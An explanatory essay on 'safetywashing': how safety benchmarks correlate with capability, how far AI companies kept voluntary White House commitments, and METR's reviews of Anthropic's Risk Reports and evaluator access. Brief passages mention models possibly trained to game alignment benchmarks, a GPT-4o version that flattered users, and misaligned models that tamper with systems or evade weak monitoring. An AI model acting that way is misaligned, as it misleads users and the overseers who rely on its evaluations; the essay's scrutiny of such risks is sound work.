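Companies often show progress on safety with benchmarks, standard tests that give each model a score. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether the models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones.

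They first needed a single number for each model's capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including mathematics problems, medical questions and tests of common sense. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have the same average and spread, so that no test counted for more just because its scores varied widely. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most:

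capability score = (weight 1 × rescaled score on test 1) + … + (weight 12 × rescaled score on test 12)

This one combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models. Treating general capability as a single quantity is therefore reasonable, although it ignores nearly 30 percent of the variation. The resulting scores look sensible. Meta's Llama-3 model with 70 billion parameters scored 4.58, the version with 8 billion scored 1.10, and a Qwen model with half a billion scored −7.56.

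Finally, the researchers compared the models' capability scores with their scores on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. It is 100 percent if the two rankings match exactly, about zero if they are unrelated, and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* models without ties,

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place, so the squared differences in rank sum to 4 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80 percent.

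The correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions whose answers are graded by a language model, and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. Both are common measures of how well a model matches human preferences, which many researchers treat as alignment. Their correlations with the amount of computation used in training were similar, at 79.8 and 61.5 percent. A company could therefore expect to raise either score by training a larger model, and could then advertise the result as better alignment.

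For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 percent. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. The comparison with that average slightly exaggerates the problem, because a score that combines 12 tests contains less noise than any single test and so tends to correlate better with other measures. But MT-Bench would still be hard to tell apart from a capability test.

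The researchers treat correlations below 40 percent as low, and some safety benchmarks are largely separate from capability. A correlation can also be negative, meaning that more capable models do worse on that measure of safety, as one would expect on a test of whether a model lacks knowledge useful for making weapons. When the correlation is low or negative, a company can't easily improve its score just by building a bigger model, so an improvement is better evidence that someone worked on safety. But a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that measured nothing would have one too.

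People can't reliably sort the benchmarks by reasoning alone. Ren and colleagues set out the usual arguments for and against treating alignment as separate from capability, and concluded that these arguments are a poor guide to the measured results. They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability.

An outsider could use the same idea to check a company's announcement. Suppose a new model scores 80 on a safety test and its predecessor scored 70, but other models as capable as the new one average 78. If the old model was typical for its capability, 8 of the 10 points would be expected from the increase in capability alone, and only 2 suggest separate progress on safety.

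### When capability is also safety

A property that improves with capability can still count as safety. A model that calculates drug doses more accurately is safer for patients, and a hospital choosing between two models has no reason to care whether the accuracy came from building a larger model or from safety research. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, but they argue that safety researchers should work on improvements that companies won't get anyway by building larger models.

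A correlation also can't show why safety scores rise. The companies with the most computing power may also employ the most safety researchers. Their models would then score well partly because of real safety work, which would look like a by-product of scale. But MT-Bench still had a 64.2 percent correlation with capability among base models, which counts against this explanation because base models have not yet had the later training that turns them into chatbots. To settle the matter, someone would have to give the same safety training to models of different sizes and compare the results.

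The 2024 results also cover models that vary widely in capability. Today's frontier models are much closer in capability, so it may explain less of the difference in their safety scores.

After working on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. The correlation test would not catch this, because a company that trained its model to pass a particular safety test could raise the score without making the model more capable. The gain would look just like real progress on safety.

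User preferences can also mislead because a model can gain votes by becoming less safe. In OpenAI's trials, for example, users seemed to like the version of GPT-4o that flattered them.

The correlation test can therefore show that a company's evidence of safety progress is mostly evidence of capability, but it can't show whether the company knew this. Many researchers sincerely regard matching human preferences as central to safety. A company that held this view on the merits would have little reason to avoid reporting the correlation, which is easy to calculate. If it kept advertising the score but refused to calculate the correlation after critics asked for it, motivated reasoning would become a more likely explanation.

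### Sixteen companies and the White House

Safetywashing can also mean that a company uses promises or a safety team to improve its reputation. Benchmark statistics don't help with this kind, but outsiders can check whether the company kept its promises. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House set up no way to monitor them.

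Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words. For example, the promise to protect unreleased model weights became three questions, on cybersecurity practices, detecting insider threats and limiting staff access. Covering 16 companies required 480 answers.

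The researchers searched company documents by hand and with an AI search tool for information available by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own publications alone showed that it had done what the question described. The researchers did not use leaks, news reports or outside analysis.

OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3 percent, equivalent to 25 of the 30 points. Apple had the lowest, 13 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places. On securing model weights, the average was only 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged just over half.

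### Why disclosure is not compliance

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. Companies also have a good reason not to publish how they protect their weights, because the details could help thieves. Some of the promises were also a poor fit for the signatories, since several of them mostly don't develop models and have few weights to protect. The 17 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how well the industry guards its models.

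A high score can also mislead, because a company's publications can show that it does safety research without showing what happened to the researchers. OpenAI got the highest score for a period in which it dissolved its Superalignment team, after reportedly not giving the team the computing power it had promised.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of the 16 companies keep a promise, but only three of them publish proof. One of the other six publishes a convincing description of a practice it has since abandoned. The score for that promise would be 4 out of 16, or 25 percent, although 62.5 percent of the companies comply. If the seven companies that comply without publishing proof then published it, the score would rise to 69 percent without any company becoming safer.

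Some of the points are also easy to earn, and a company with no interest in safety might earn them. One is for reporting what the company's models can do, which is part of advertising them, and another is for supporting programs that train students and workers to benefit from AI.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their progress six months after making such commitments, partly to clarify whether the commitments changed what they did. These reports would be more useful for judging sincerity than the total score. The current scores mainly reflect how willing and able each company was to document its conduct. A company might score low because of indifference, secrecy or a small policy department, or high because of real effort or a large communications staff.

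### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the argument for it

Reviewers with access to a company's private records can check claims that can't be verified from its public documents. Anthropic's revised scaling policy requires regular Risk Reports, and METR has reviewed parts of several. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section of the February report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low.

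Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected that the sample was too small and that the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had since suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. Like the description given by Goldman's blindfolded speaker, Anthropic's conclusion may be correct even though the evidence it offered was weak.

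Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covered more capable models, including one it called Model 2, which was more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic had not released Model 2, but its staff used it heavily. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of the risk of models tampering with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low," citing recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

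The report bases its argument about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) on eight main claims. Among other things, it claims that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment.

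Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

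It matters which reason is correct, because the reasons will not all apply to the next model. In simplified form,

risk = chance of serious misalignment × chance that a misaligned model is capable enough × chance that safeguards fail

The numbers below are invented. The company and the reviewer agree about the models' capability but not about the other two factors.

| | Misaligned | Capable enough | Safeguards fail | Risk of catastrophe |
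|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, company's estimate | 2% | 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 500,000 |
| Current model, reviewer's estimate | 50% | 0.1% | 50% | 1 in 4,000 |
| Next model, company's estimate | 2% | 50% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Next model, reviewer's estimate | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 in 8 |

The company and the reviewer might both call the current risk low. Once models become capable enough, the company would still estimate a risk of 1 in 1,000, while the reviewer would expect a disaster. A company that treats the reviewer's agreement about the current model as approval of its safeguards would be making a serious mistake. Limited capability is also a temporary protection, because frontier developers are working hard to make their models more capable. METR's review covered Anthropic's models as of July, and by November Anthropic had released one that set a capability record.

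In November, METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models as of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to SiliconANGLE, the August report had set the point of concern at a doubling in the pace of AI progress and concluded that Anthropic's models had not reached it, though Anthropic acknowledged being less confident about this.

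In all three reviews, METR found Anthropic's account more reassuring than the evidence justified. One would expect motivated reasoning to produce errors that keep favoring the company. But three reviews by one organization are a small sample, and a reviewer looking for gaps will find some in almost any long argument. Anthropic also raised its own risk estimate in August and gave METR the withheld examples that later counted against it, which a cynical company would have had reason to avoid.

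### What evaluators may publish

The October review was less thorough than the criticism might suggest. Jurkovic and colleagues called it "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They also worked under old terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything.

Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic saw the draft. Anthropic allowed an unfavorable review to appear less than a week before it publicly filed to sell shares, when it needed to reassure investors. This is some evidence of candor. But five days before the review came out, Anthropic had announced that it would give up its veto over METR's future work, so vetoing this review would have been embarrassing.

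That announcement, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), gave METR staff employee-like access. Six of them now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators. Anthropic named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators too, but gave its evaluators other than METR less access and narrower rights to publish.

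*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the publication terms. Anthropic can't veto a METR report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR may publicly describe the redactions and state whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

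OpenAI announced its own arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November. About a month earlier, it had fired the researcher who had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

| Arrangement | What evaluators can examine | What the company can do to their report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal Risk Report | Veto it or redact any part |
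| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk team can see | Redact within set categories, but not veto |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

OpenAI's terms also let the evaluators publish independently. A delay in publishing could matter a great deal, because a warning about a model is much less useful after the model is released. Whether the power to request a delay does any harm will depend on how long the delays are and how often evaluators feel able to refuse.

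### What the redactions removed

Another METR study shows that a company can remove much of the evidence even without a veto. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used extensive private data to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

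Readers could see everything METR wrote in its October review, but METR had seen little beyond one report. METR saw much more for the later assessment, though much less of what persuaded it was visible to readers. Evaluators with deeper access will continue to have this problem of not being able to show readers their evidence, because they will see more that the company wants to keep private.

METR reports that Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential details from helping other developers move faster. That is a safety reason, since faster rivals would make the race more dangerous, but also a commercial one, since Anthropic competes with them. The redactions are therefore almost no evidence of which reason mattered more to Anthropic.

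The redactions do make METR's conclusions harder to check. Before they were made, Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views. Publishing it would also let readers tell which evaluators were competent and make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside scientists would be most useful when evidence is ambiguous in this way, but they could not see it.

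### Whether the evaluators are independent

In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take back any authority METR had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center where some of those employees are based. Gyges pointed out that financial auditors with comparable ties would have to step aside.

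METR doesn't have the usual financial conflict of interest. Anthropic does not pay it for this work, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. METR has also criticized the Risk Reports, which makes it less plausible that it exists to please Anthropic. However, METR needs access to do its work, and an evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften its findings. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings.

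An embedded team can still see things that benchmarks and public documents don't show, such as whether staff use the safeguards a company describes, and perhaps whether internal estimates of a model's danger match what executives were telling the public at the time. Much higher internal estimates would be strong evidence of cynicism, but even if the estimates matched, the company's risk team might have talked itself into a convenient figure.

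The arrangement could also help with that problem, because Anthropic's staff now know before they assess the next model that METR will examine their judgments. Kunda's findings suggest that this should reduce their bias. If METR calls a redaction unjustified, outsiders should watch whether Anthropic restores the passage or explains which of its categories the passage fell into. If it does neither, they will learn something about the company even though they cannot read the missing text.
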